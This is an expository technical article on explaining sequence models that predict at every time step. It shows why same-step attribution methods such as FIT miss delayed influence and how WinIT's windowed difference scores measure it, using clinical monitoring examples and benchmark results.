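# Delayed influence in sequential models: why single-step attribution misses it and how windowed scores measure it

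## Models that predict at every time step, and what delayed influence is

Delayed influence is the effect of an input on a prediction that a model makes some time after reading that input. It occurs in sequence models, which are machine-learning models that process data in order, such as a patient's hourly measurements, daily exchange rates, or the words of a text. Many of these models make a new prediction after every item. A blood result that arrives at ten in the morning may leave the ten o'clock prediction unchanged but raise the one at noon. Explaining the noon prediction then requires looking back two hours, and a method that compares each input only with the prediction made at the same moment will miss the blood result's effect.

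Such methods come from explainability research, which studies which inputs a model's output depends on. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, trace most of them to static data such as images, where there is one input and one output, so timing doesn't arise. Work on time series has often stayed close to that case. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, observe that tests of time-series explanations have concentrated on models that read a whole sequence and predict once, at the end. When a model predicts at every step, we have to specify which prediction we mean when we ask how important a reading was.

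### A monitor that predicts every 15 minutes

Hospital monitoring is the usual example. *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor for patients who have just had heart or chest surgery. Every 15 minutes it takes in 96 features (measured quantities such as heart rate or blood urea) and outputs the probability that the patient will develop a serious acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of the operation. A patient who stays the full week gets up to 672 predictions. On 350 test patients, the monitor's predictions were more accurate than those of seven experienced physicians, so there is some reason to find out what the monitor's predictions depend on.

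An observation is the value of one feature at one time step. The observation occurs at step a, and the prediction to be explained occurs at step b. The model has no access to future observations, so b is never earlier than a, and the gap b − a is the lag. The model estimates $p(y_b \mid X_{1:b})$, the probability of each possible outcome y at step b given all observations from step 1 to step b. Any of these observations may affect the prediction. Delayed influence is any effect an observation has at a lag greater than zero.

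For each of 22 classes of drug that can harm the kidneys, the kidney monitor's model receives a 1 in the 15-minute slice right after a dose and a 0 in every other slice. A dose at 8:00 a.m. can therefore affect the prediction at noon, 16 steps later, only if the model carries information forward from that slice. For laboratory values, however, Rank and colleagues filled gaps with the last known value, so a creatinine result from 8:00 is repeated in every slice until the next test. The noon prediction may then depend on a copy of the morning's result, and whether that counts as delayed influence depends partly on how the data were laid out.

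### How an early reading reaches a later prediction

A toy monitor reads three features at each time step. Feature 1 has a single abnormally high value, a spike, at step 5. The monitor's alarm probability is 0.02 through step 6 and 0.98 from step 7 on, and features 2 and 3 have no effect on it. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark called Delayed Spike with the same pattern, where the label switches two steps after the spike.

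The kidney monitor is a recurrent network, and a recurrent network carries the past in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it rewrites at every step. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) gives the general form:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(s_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ holds all the features at step t, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. An observation at step a can affect the prediction at a later step b only through the chain of states from $s_a$ to $s_b$. The state has a fixed size however long the sequence gets, so new and old information must share the same space, and training determines what the state keeps.

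The toy monitor's state needs only one number. The number stays at 0 until a spike arrives, changes to 1, then increases by 1 per step until it reaches 3 and stays there. The output is 0.98 when the number is 3 and 0.02 otherwise. The spike at step 5 sets the number to 1, and the number rises to 2 at step 6 and 3 at step 7, when the alarm goes off. At steps 5 and 6, the spike has changed the state but not yet the output.

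At each step, other monitors reread only the last W steps, called the look-back window. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors of this type. With W = 3, the spike at step 5 is the newest of three readings at step 5, the middle one at step 6 and the oldest at step 7. The model can learn to raise the alarm when the spike is in the oldest position, which gives the two-step delay without any memory. At step 8 the window covers steps 6 to 8, so it no longer includes the spike and the probability must fall back to 0.02. Keeping the alarm up through step 14 would take a window of at least ten steps. The longest possible lag is W − 1 steps, which is known in advance. A recurrent network has no such cut-off, so an observation's influence may fade early or persist for hundreds of steps.

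*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) puts models that attend only to a fixed local window in the same class as recurrent ones, because both hold an amount of information that does not grow with the sequence. The two designs can also be combined, as when Kim and colleagues run a recurrent network inside each look-back window, which still cannot use anything from before the window. A transformer with full attention differs from both because it can use every earlier item directly, but *When Less Memory Helps* points out that its memory grows in step with the context. Yadav and Subbian use a transformer for their monitor and block attention to later steps with a triangular mask, so the monitor also predicts at every step from the past alone.

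### Scoring an observation

A feature attribution assigns each observation a number for its contribution to one chosen output. For time series, *TIMING* (2025) defines it as a grid with one entry for each feature at each time step. A positive entry means the observation raised the predicted probability of the chosen class, and a negative entry means it lowered it. Some methods report only the size of the effect, not its sign.

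Two common ways to compute attribution scores are removal and the gradient. Removal replaces an observation with a substitute value, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 published methods in this way. They differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements into a score. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. The two methods can disagree badly. Suppose the toy monitor counts any value above 3 as a spike, and the spike at step 5 has height 10. Lowering it to 9.9 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, but removing it lowers the alarm probability from 0.98 to 0.02.

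Removing a value from the input means replacing it with another. A baseline is a fixed reference input that stands for "no information", such as zero or the feature's average in the training data. Some gradient methods also use a baseline, adding up gradients along a path from it to the real input. A generator is a separate model, trained on the same kind of data, that produces plausible substitute values from the earlier observations. Tonekaboni and colleagues and Leung and colleagues both use generators, largely because a crude substitute can make the sequence unlike anything the model was trained on, and the output on such an input may mean very little.

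### The table of pairwise influence

Pairwise influence, I(a,b), is a score for the effect of the observation at step a on the prediction at step b. For one feature the scores fit into a table with observation times as rows and prediction times as columns. In the toy monitor, let I(a,b) be the absolute change in the alarm probability at b after an ordinary value of feature 1 replaces the reading at a. The part of its table from step 4 to step 9 looks like this:

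| Observation | b = 4 | b = 5 | b = 6 | b = 7 | b = 8 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 5 | | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| a = 6 | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 7 | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 8 | | | | | 0 | 0 |
| a = 9 | | | | | | 0 |

The cells at the lower left are empty because an observation cannot affect a prediction made before it. The diagonal holds same-step influence, and the cells to its right hold delayed influence. In this table the whole diagonal is zero. The spike accounts for the alarm completely (0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96), and all of that influence is delayed by two or more steps.

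A column explains one prediction. For example, the column for b = 7 traces the alarm to the reading at step 5. Most attribution methods produce one column at a time. A row shows how one observation influences later predictions, and a single importance score for the spike has to summarise its whole row.

The entries are harder to compute for ordinary clinical data than for the toy monitor. The toy monitor's other readings contain no information about the spike, so replacing one value removes all of it. Real heart rates at neighbouring steps contain much of the same information, so replacing one value doesn't remove it all. Leung and colleagues therefore define I(a,b) as the difference between the effects of two removals.

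The table also gets large. Yadav and Subbian work with a monitor that reads 231 features every five minutes for seven days and estimates the risk of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. One patient therefore has 2,016 steps and 465,696 observations, and the triangular tables for all the features hold about 470 million entries. Nine of the 14 attribution methods they tried return the full square for each feature, with one map of the whole stay per prediction. They also report that removal methods that replace or shuffle single values or short stretches give scores to observations later than the prediction. A model with a triangular mask cannot depend on those observations, so entries below the diagonal indicate a fault in the scoring and offer an easy way to check it.

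Models that forecast many future steps at once have a related table with a different shape. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains models that read 24 past steps and forecast the next 24. All the inputs come before all the outputs, so the table is a full rectangle of 576 cells per feature, with no diagonal where input and output times match. Its columns also differ in kind, because the model reads no new input between one forecast step and the next.

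### Where the delay comes from

An entry to the right of the diagonal can have at least three origins, and they call for different readings of the same number.

The target itself may change late. If the condition that the toy monitor reports begins two steps after a spike, then 0.02 is the right answer at steps 5 and 6. Such delays are common. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) lists the lag before financial trouble crosses the Atlantic, the travel time of a signal along a nerve fibre, and the interval between a regulator gene's activity and its target's. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that significant kidney damage starts about 48 hours before doctors can diagnose the injury.

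However, a delay in the body need not appear as a delay in the model. A monitor that estimates risk over the next 12 hours can respond to an early sign at once, because the sign already bears on its target. Even a model trained with no lead time can respond early. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise kidney injury at its onset, yet when run continuously at three hospital sites, it gave its first alert a median of 73 to 93 hours before the injury. Medical knowledge about lags is therefore a poor guide to where the entries in a model's table will fall, so they have to be computed.

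Delay can also come from a need for confirmation, since one low blood-oxygen reading may only mean a loose sensor. Suppose a monitor raises its alarm score from 0.02 to 0.98 only when the last three readings are all low. If the readings are low from step 5 on, the score rises at step 7. With a normal reading at step 5 instead, the score at step 7 stays at 0.02, so I(5,7) = 0.96. The score at step 8 depends only on the readings at steps 6, 7 and 8, so I(5,8) = 0, and the delayed influence lasts exactly one step. The readings at steps 6 and 7 also have an influence of 0.96 on the prediction at step 7, so the three influences sum to 2.88, although the prediction rose by only 0.96. When several observations are jointly necessary, removing them one at a time gives each full credit, so their influence scores sum to more than the change they explain.

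In these toy examples, a late target is easy to distinguish from a need for confirmation. Changing the readings at steps 6 and 7 does not affect the spike monitor's alarm at step 7, but it cancels the oxygen monitor's alarm. Clinical definitions can make the distinction less clear. One criterion for kidney injury that Rank and colleagues used is urine flow below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour for at least 12 hours, or 48 of their time steps, so the target itself includes the wait for confirmation.

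Finally, an observation may matter only in combination with a later one. Yadav and Subbian define circulatory failure as blood lactate above 2 millimoles per litre together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury or a drug that supports the circulation. Suppose a monitor reports whether this condition holds now, a lactate result of 3 arrives at step 5 while the pressure is normal, and the pressure drops to 60 at step 7. The alarm goes up at step 7, and removing either reading brings it back down. The pressure reading scores 0.96 on the diagonal and the lactate result scores 0.96 at a lag of two. Had the pressure never dropped, every entry in the lactate row would be zero, so the influence of an observation can depend on events that come after it. (The example assumes that the lactate value enters the data once, as the drug doses do in the kidney monitor. If copies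 fill the later steps, replacing only the value at step 5 changes nothing.)

Confirmation and combination look alike in the table because both need a later observation to complete them. The later reading repeats the earlier evidence in confirmation and adds something different in combination. Telling them apart requires looking at the readings themselves or running a test that removes several together. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their score to handle groups of features so that it could capture combinations. For example, heart rate and blood pressure that change independently of each other can indicate instability in a patient. But their groups contain only readings taken at the same step. They describe what an extension to non-instantaneous attribution would require but leave it outside the scope of their work.

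## What single-step scores measure and why they miss delayed influence

A single-step score compares an observation only with the prediction made at the same time step. It therefore uses only the diagonal of the pairwise influence table, which is all zeros for the toy monitor. The main example is Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed in 2020. FIT starts from the sensible idea that if the prediction changes when a new set of readings arrives, the important readings are the ones that account for the change.

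### How FIT scores an observation

FIT measures the distance between two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. If an alarm probability goes from 0.02 to 0.98, the KL divergence of the new prediction from the old one is 0.96 × ln 49, or about 3.74 nats.

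Let S be a set of features, often just one, and let $x_a^S$ be their values at step a. The observation and the prediction share a time step here, so a stands for both. The score is

$$\text{FIT}(S,a) = D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:a}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:a-1})\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:a}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:a-1}, x_a^S)\big)$$

The first term, the temporal shift, is how far the prediction moved between step a − 1 and step a. The second term is the part of that shift that S leaves unexplained. It compares the full prediction at step a with a partial prediction based on everything up to step a − 1 plus the readings in S, with all other readings at step a treated as unknown. If the two predictions match, the second term is zero and S gets credit for the whole shift.

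A single-step score works well for a monitor that raises its alarm at the same step as a spike. When the spike is kept and the other features are unknown, the partial prediction is 0.98, so the spike scores 3.74. When feature 2 is kept and the spike is unknown, ordinary values replace it and the partial prediction is 0.02. The unexplained part is then 3.74, so feature 2 scores zero.

Both terms have the same first distribution, so part of each cancels and the score becomes

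$$\text{FIT}(S,a) = \sum_y p(y \mid X_{1:a})\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid X_{1:a-1}, x_a^S)}{p(y \mid X_{1:a-1})}$$

A positive score means the readings in S bring the old prediction closer to the new one, zero means they bring it no closer, and a negative score means they push it further away. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.50 when a normal lactate result and a drop in blood pressure arrive together, and the new risk is 0.60. The lactate result alone would have lowered the risk to 0.20. The temporal shift is 0.02 nats and the unexplained part is 0.38, so the lactate result scores 0.02 − 0.38 = −0.36. The sign does not indicate whether risk rose or fell, since a reading that fully explains a fall from 0.98 to 0.02 also scores +3.74.

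A KL divergence cannot be negative, so FIT cannot score an observation higher than the temporal shift at that observation's step. This limit causes most of FIT's problems with delayed influence.

### Filling in the unknown readings

A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so FIT needs a generator to supply them. Tonekaboni and colleagues use a recurrent network that reads the history up to step a − 1 and outputs a joint Gaussian distribution for all features at step a. This distribution includes the correlations between features, so if heart rate and blood pressure usually move together, a known heart rate narrows the range of plausible blood pressures.

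The calculation for one set S at one step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on all data up to step a, and take its output from step a − 1 as the old prediction.
2. Use the generator to get the distribution of the other features at step a, given the history and the actual readings in S.
3. Draw values for those features, put them in place of the real ones and run the model. Repeat this L times.
4. Average the L outputs to get the partial prediction.
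5. Compute the two divergences and subtract the second from the first.

The generator affects the scores as much as the model does. In the example of the monitor with the immediate alarm, suppose instead that a spike at this step had a 50% chance given the history. With feature 2 kept and feature 1 drawn from the generator, half the draws contain a spike and the partial prediction is 0.50. The unexplained part falls to 0.60 nats, so feature 2 scores 3.14 even though the monitor does not use it. This happens even though the generator is perfectly accurate, because the old prediction of 0.02 did not account for the chance of a spike, which the generator's draws include.

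Inaccurate generators add their own errors. When Tonekaboni and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer pointed out that a Gaussian generator suits continuous measurements but not yes-or-no inputs, which are common in hospital data. The reviewer also noted that estimating all the correlations gets harder as the number of features grows. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the generator had been trained well enough to produce reliable substitutes.

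### Same-step occlusion

Feature occlusion (FO) is a simpler method that replaces one observation, leaves the rest unchanged, and records how much the prediction at that step changes. FIT instead keeps the chosen observation and replaces the others. FO draws the substitute from a uniform distribution, which can produce values that never appeared in training. Augmented feature occlusion (AFO), which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced for comparison with FIT, draws the substitute from the feature's values in the data.

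Occlusion can in principle measure an observation's effect on any later prediction. It is a single-step score only when the calculation stops at the observation's own step, as in Tonekaboni and colleagues' comparison of occlusion with FIT.

### The toy monitor under FIT

When the spike arrives at step 5, the toy monitor's prediction stays at 0.02, so the temporal shift is zero and the spike's score can be at most zero. The score is exactly zero because replacing features 2 and 3 changes nothing. A better generator or more samples would not help, because the formula for step 5 does not include the prediction at step 7, and the spike would score zero however large its later effect.

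At step 7, when the alarm goes off, the temporal shift is 3.74 nats. To score feature 2, FIT keeps feature 2's reading and replaces the readings of features 1 and 3. Earlier readings had already determined the alarm, so the partial prediction is still 0.98 and feature 2 gets the full 3.74. Features 1 and 3 each get 3.74 for the same reason.

| FIT score (nats) | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
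|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 (spike) | 0 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 0 |

FIT misses the one observation that mattered and assigns full credit to three that did not. The false credit comes from the first term, which compares the new prediction with the previous one. The difference between them includes both the effect of the new readings and any delayed effect of older ones. Here the whole difference is delayed effect, so even an empty set S, with no reading from step 7 kept, would score 3.74. A simple check is to replace every reading at a step. If the prediction still moves, at least part of the move has an earlier cause.

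The occlusion methods FO and AFO also give the spike a score of zero at step 5, but at step 7 they give every feature zero, because replacing any one reading leaves the alarm on. A user would see an alarm with no explanation, which is less misleading than an explanation that names every feature.

Something like the FIT pattern may occur in real data. When Leung and colleagues plotted importance scores for a model of hospital mortality, FIT tended to mark many features at the same time step as important. Delayed effects could cause this, but so could several vital signs changing together, and the plots don't show which explanation is right.

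### The Delayed Spike benchmark

To test the problem on trained networks, Leung and colleagues modified Spike, a data set that Tonekaboni and colleagues had used to test FIT. Each Spike example has three randomly generated series of 80 time steps, with occasional spikes. The label is 0 until the first spike in feature 1, then 1 for the rest of the example. In their version, Delayed Spike, the label changes two steps after that spike. Everything else stays the same, so comparing the two data sets isolates the effect of the delay.

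The model was a recurrent network with one layer of 200 units. The results are averages over five training runs on different parts of the data. Each example has 240 observations, and only one, the first spike in feature 1, counts as the correct explanation. A good method should give that observation the highest score.

Leung and colleagues report two measures, mean rank and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Mean rank is the average position of the correct observation when a method's scores are sorted from highest to lowest, so 1 is perfect and a random order would average 120.5. At each position in this sorted list, precision is the share of observations so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct observations found so far. If there is a single correct observation, at rank r, recall rises from 0 to 1 at that rank, and precision there is 1/r. The curve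 is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1/r), so the AUPRC is 1/(2r), except at rank 1, where it is defined as 1.

The AUPRC therefore drops steeply with rank, from 0.25 at rank 2 to 0.125 at rank 4 and 0.05 at rank 10. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a more common measure, would still be 0.987 at rank 4 of 240, so Leung and colleagues chose not to use it here.

Leung and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own, WinIT. DeepLIFT, GradSHAP and Integrated Gradients trace a prediction back to the inputs, and Dynamask learns which observations the model needs. WinIT combines an observation's effects on several consecutive predictions.

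| Method | Spike: AUPRC | Spike: mean rank | Delayed Spike: AUPRC | Delayed Spike: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 1.02 | 0.002 | 167.6 |
| AFO | 0.944 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 26.1 |
| FO | 0.187 | 5.22 | 0.005 | 15.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 1.21 | 0.883 | 1.31 |
| GradSHAP | 0.426 | 2.74 | 0.465 | 2.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 3.00 | 0.421 | 3.08 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 1.00 | 0.502 | 1.13 |
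| WinIT | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

A two-step delay reduces FIT from 0.803 to 0.002 and AFO from 0.944 to 0.005. The five methods that are not tied to a single step each lose at most 0.005. FO also falls, but this is weaker evidence than the other two drops because FO was already poor and very unstable on the original task, with an average of 0.187 and a standard deviation of 0.332.

FIT's mean rank of 167.6 is worse than a random order would give. The formula explains why the spike gets no credit, but not why it ranks in the bottom half. It may rank there because the temporal shift at the spike's step is close to zero, so any error in the unexplained part makes the score negative. Such errors could be larger at a spike because the generator predicts the other features from a value far outside the usual range.

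The smaller differences in the table may partly reflect how the metrics were computed. FO's mean rank of 15.6 would imply an AUPRC of at least 0.03 if the formula applied to each example separately, but the reported figure is 0.005. Tied scores could cause this mismatch, and so could sorting the observations of many examples in one list. Ties matter for Dynamask, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. On a harder synthetic data set called State, Leung and colleagues found that Dynamask's AUPRC dropped from 0.278 to 0.038 under a stricter way of computing the area. Its mean rank went from 80 to 180 when tied observations got the average rank of their group instead of the best. The collapse of FIT and AFO is far too large for these choices to explain.

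### What causes the failure

Although FIT, FO and AFO differ in what they replace and how they choose substitutes, all three miss delayed influence because they use only the prediction made at the observation's own step. Giving each observation a single score isn't the cause, since all eight methods do that and five of them still detect delayed influence.

Varying WinIT's prediction window is a more direct test. The window is the number N of consecutive predictions over which WinIT combines an observation's effects. With N = 1, WinIT uses only the prediction made at the observation's own step, so it is also a single-step score. Leung and colleagues ran it on Delayed Spike with every N from 1 to 10, keeping the model and the method of replacing observations the same. Performance improved substantially up to N = 3, the smallest window that includes the prediction two steps after the spike,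 and then levelled off. This comparison is better evidence than WinIT's near-perfect score in the table, since Leung and colleagues designed both the benchmark and WinIT.

AFO can also score observations from earlier steps. Kim and colleagues applied it to Delayed Spike with a model that rereads the last 40 steps, and scored every observation in that window by its effect on the change in the model's output between the two latest steps. They then removed the 50 highest-scoring observations one after another and added up the changes in the output. The total was 0.257 for AFO's ranking and 0.291 for Integrated Gradients'. Removing AFO's 50 lowest-scoring observations gave a total of 0.008. So AFO could distinguish observations that mattered from ones that didn't when it scored the whole window. The test doesn't show whether AFO ranked the spike itself first, and its figures can't be compared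 with the AUPRC values.

A small example without a trained network also shows that methods that score observations individually can credit an earlier observation. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a forecaster that takes two consecutive values of one series and outputs their weighted sum. The earlier value has its own weight in the sum, so its correct score must be above zero. Integrated Gradients gives it 0.40, and KernelSHAP, a removal method that scores each input against the one forecast, gives it 0.42.

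The evidence from Delayed Spike is limited to a delay of exactly two steps, with one correct observation per example. The code that Leung, Rooke and colleagues released includes versions with delays of one, three and four steps, but the published comparison uses only the two-step version. The rule that generated the labels also determines which observation counts as correct, but a trained network might in principle get the labels right in some other way. These limits matter little for FIT, because its failure follows from the formula whenever a prediction does not change at the observation's own step.

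### When a same-step score is enough

FIT identifies which of the readings that have just arrived moved the prediction, a narrower task than finding all the observations the prediction depends on. A nurse often wants to know this when a risk score jumps, and FIT can be good at it. On State, which has no built-in delay, Leung and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.23 for FIT, against 0.027 for FO and AFO and about 0.022 for the three methods that trace predictions back to inputs. WinIT did only slightly better than FIT, at 0.26.

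There is also a more general defence. Suppose a model forecasts one fixed outcome, such as whether a patient will survive this hospital stay, and always gives the true probability of that outcome given the data so far. Call its predictions at steps a and b $p_a$ and $p_b$. By the law of total expectation,

$$p_a = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_b \mid X_{1:a}\,]$$

An ideal forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might give later. If a spike at step 5 guarantees that the prediction at step 7 will be 0.98, whatever arrives in between, the prediction at step 5 must already be 0.98. Because an ideal forecaster revises its estimate as soon as informative data arrive, FIT credits those data at the right time.

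The spike still has a delayed influence on such a model, since removing it would also change the predictions at steps 6 and 7. But it affects the prediction at its own step too, so a single-step score can detect it. The kidney monitor that Rank and colleagues describe has the right kind of target, because all its predictions for a patient concern the same seven days after the operation.

A distant target can have a similar effect in practice. The reviewer who raised the problem of delayed effects with Tonekaboni and colleagues accepted that their hospital experiments avoided it by placing the target 48 hours in the future. An early sign can then change the prediction immediately, even if its effect on the patient comes a day later. The reviewer added that this solution would not work in general, and gave drugs as an example of inputs with negligible immediate effects and substantial later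 ones.

The argument requires every prediction to concern the same outcome. In Delayed Spike, the outcome is the label at the current step, which stays 0 until two steps after the spike. A perfect model should therefore keep its prediction low at step 5 and raise it at step 7, and FIT fails on such a model. Targets with a moving horizon can cause the same problem. Suppose a monitor estimates the risk of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours, and some sign always appears exactly 20 hours before a failure. An ideal monitor would leave its estimate unchanged for eight hours after the sign, then raise it without any new information because the expected failure has just come within the horizon. FIT would credit whatever readings arrived in that hour.

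A trained network need not behave like an ideal forecaster, even when the outcome is fixed. Suppose a monitor averages its last three raw scores to smooth its output, and a spike at step 5 permanently moves the raw score from 0.02 to 0.98. The output rises to 0.34 at step 5, 0.66 at step 6 and 0.98 at step 7. FIT gives the spike 0.70 nats for the first rise. For the later rises, it gives 0.21 nats to every feature at step 6 and 0.33 to every feature at step 7, although none of those readings had any effect. I(5,7) for the spike is 0.96, so the same-step score captures only the start of its influence. This seriously limits the defence, because people use explanation methods partly to check whether a model reacts to the right things at the right time, and a score that is reliable only when the model already does so can't be used for that check.

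Even when an ideal forecaster predicts a fixed outcome, some observations matter mainly in combination with later ones. Suppose a high lactate result at step 5 leads to circulatory failure only if blood pressure drops at step 7, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The risk is 0.98 with a drop and 0.02 without one. The forecast rises from about 0.02 to 0.116 when the lactate result arrives, then to 0.98 when the pressure falls. FIT gives the lactate result 0.11 nats and the pressure reading 2.02. These scores correctly show when the forecast changed, but they make the lactate result look nearly irrelevant to the final prediction, which depended on both observations.

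In an extreme case, the earlier observation gets no credit. Suppose two independent readings are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome occurs only if they differ. The first reading alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so even an ideal forecaster's prediction doesn't change until the second arrives, and FIT gives the second all the credit. The reviewers of Tonekaboni and colleagues raised two more ordinary cases. One was a model whose prediction changes only if the same feature equals 1 at two consecutive steps, where FIT gives importance only to the later value. The other was a label that changes at the second spike, where it isn't obvious which spike should get the credit. The reviewer suggested scoring ranges of time steps as well as sets of features. The summary review described non-instantaneous attribution as a common comment by the reviewers and asked Tonekaboni and colleagues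 to consider revising the paper to address it.

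## Measuring the effect of one observation on one later prediction

One way to score an observation's effect on a later prediction is to delete the observation and measure how much the prediction changes. This works for the toy monitor's spike but often fails on real data, where neighbouring readings carry much of the same information. Leung and colleagues designed the pairwise score in their method, Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT), to fix this.

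### Why deleting one reading fails

Suppose a monitor outputs an alarm probability of 0.98 if any of the last three heart rates is above 120, and 0.02 otherwise. A patient's heart rate is about 80 up to step 4, then 130, 132 and 131 at steps 5, 6 and 7, so the alarm probability at step 7 is 0.98. Replacing the reading at step 5 with 80 doesn't change that probability, because the other two readings are still above 120. The same is true if only the reading at step 6 or step 7 is replaced. Replacing readings one at a time therefore gives every heart rate a score of zero, although the monitor uses only heart rates.

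The oxygen monitor described earlier has the opposite problem: all three low readings are necessary, so one-at-a-time deletion gives them too much credit.

In forecasting models, Zhao and colleagues found that changing inputs one at a time gave too little credit to inputs that could replace each other, and they built an artificial example to confirm that redundancy was the cause. Scores that also accounted for combinations of inputs better predicted which deletions would damage forecasts on new data. Zhao and colleagues replaced deleted inputs with the training mean both in that test and when computing the scores, so the advantage might be different with other substitutes.

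Deleting one reading can also create an implausible record, such as a heart rate of 130, then 80, then 131.

### The difference score

WinIT removes runs of readings instead of single ones. To score the reading at step a for the prediction at step b, it does the following:

1. Run the model on the real data up to step b and keep the prediction.
2. Replace the feature's readings at every step from a to b, leaving all other features as they are. Run the model again and measure how far the new prediction is from the original.
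3. Restore the reading at a, so that only the readings from a + 1 to b are replaced, and measure the distance again.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first.

The first removal takes out the reading at *a* along with any later readings that repeat its information. The second measures how much of the effect comes from the later readings alone. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives the credit for the reading at *a*.

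Let S be the feature and $X_{a:b}^{S^c}$ the readings of all other features from a to b. The removal effect R(a,b) is

$$R(a,b) = \big\|\, p(y_b \mid X_{1:b}) - p(y_b \mid X_{1:a-1}, X_{a:b}^{S^c}) \,\big\|_1$$

The double bars mean the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. The pairwise score is

$$I(a,b) = R(a,b) - R(a+1,b) \;\text{ for } a < b, \qquad I(b,b) = R(b,b)$$

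The case a = b needs its own line because there are no later readings to remove.

For the toy monitor, suppose the substitutes are always ordinary values. The spike at step 5 sets off the alarm at step 7, and removing feature 1 over longer and longer stretches gives these results:

| Steps removed | Alarm probability at step 7 | Removal effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.98 | 0 | I(7,7) = 0 |
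| 6 to 7 | 0.98 | 0 | I(6,7) = 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.02 | 1.92 | I(5,7) = 1.92 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.02 | 1.92 | I(4,7) = 0 |

The spike's score is 1.92 instead of the 0.96 in the earlier table because this distance adds the 0.96 fall in the probability of an alarm to the equal rise in the probability of no alarm. The reading at step 4 scores zero because both of its removals include the spike, and the readings at steps 6 and 7 score zero because none of theirs do.

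The heart-rate monitor gets the same three scores. Removing steps 6 and 7 leaves the reading of 130 at step 5, so the alarm stays on. Removing step 5 as well turns it off. The reading at step 5, where the high heart rate began, gets a score of 1.92.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Leung and colleagues tried three distances between the original prediction P and the prediction Q after removal. The prediction difference is the sum of absolute differences used above. The second is the KL divergence of P from Q, which FIT also uses. The third, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both predictions with their average M:

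$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

For the spike, the prediction difference is 1.92, out of a maximum of 2, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.60 nats, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. The KL divergence, which has no upper limit, is 3.74 nats.

That matters when one distance is subtracted from another. Suppose the alarm probability is 0.02 with the later readings removed and 0.002 with the reading at step 4 removed as well. Few users would care about this change. The reading at step 4 would score 0.036 with the prediction difference but 2.26 with the KL divergence, more than half the spike's score.

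The choice among the three measures made little difference on hospital data. Leung and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring observations from each patient's record and measured how much worse a mortality model became at ranking patients by risk. The area under the model's receiver operating characteristic curve fell by 0.076 with the prediction difference and by 0.072 with each of the other two measures (standard deviations 0.006 to 0.007). Leung and colleagues chose the prediction difference.

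### Substitutes for a whole stretch of readings

Removing a feature from a to b requires plausible substitutes for up to N consecutive steps, where N is the length of the prediction window. WinIT's generator reads all features up to step a − 1 and outputs a distribution for the missing feature at each step from a to b. Like FIT, WinIT averages the model's predictions over L sets of substitutes:

$$p(y_b \mid X_{1:a-1}, X_{a:b}^{S^c}) \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p\big(y_b \mid X_{1:a-1}, X_{a:b}^{S^c}, \hat{X}_{a:b}^{(l)}\big)$$

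Here $\hat{X}_{a:b}^{(l)}$ is the l-th set of substitutes. The generator is a recurrent network with 50 units. It predicts a normal distribution for each missing reading and draws the readings at different steps independently, so a substitute heart rate can vary more from one step to the next than a real one.

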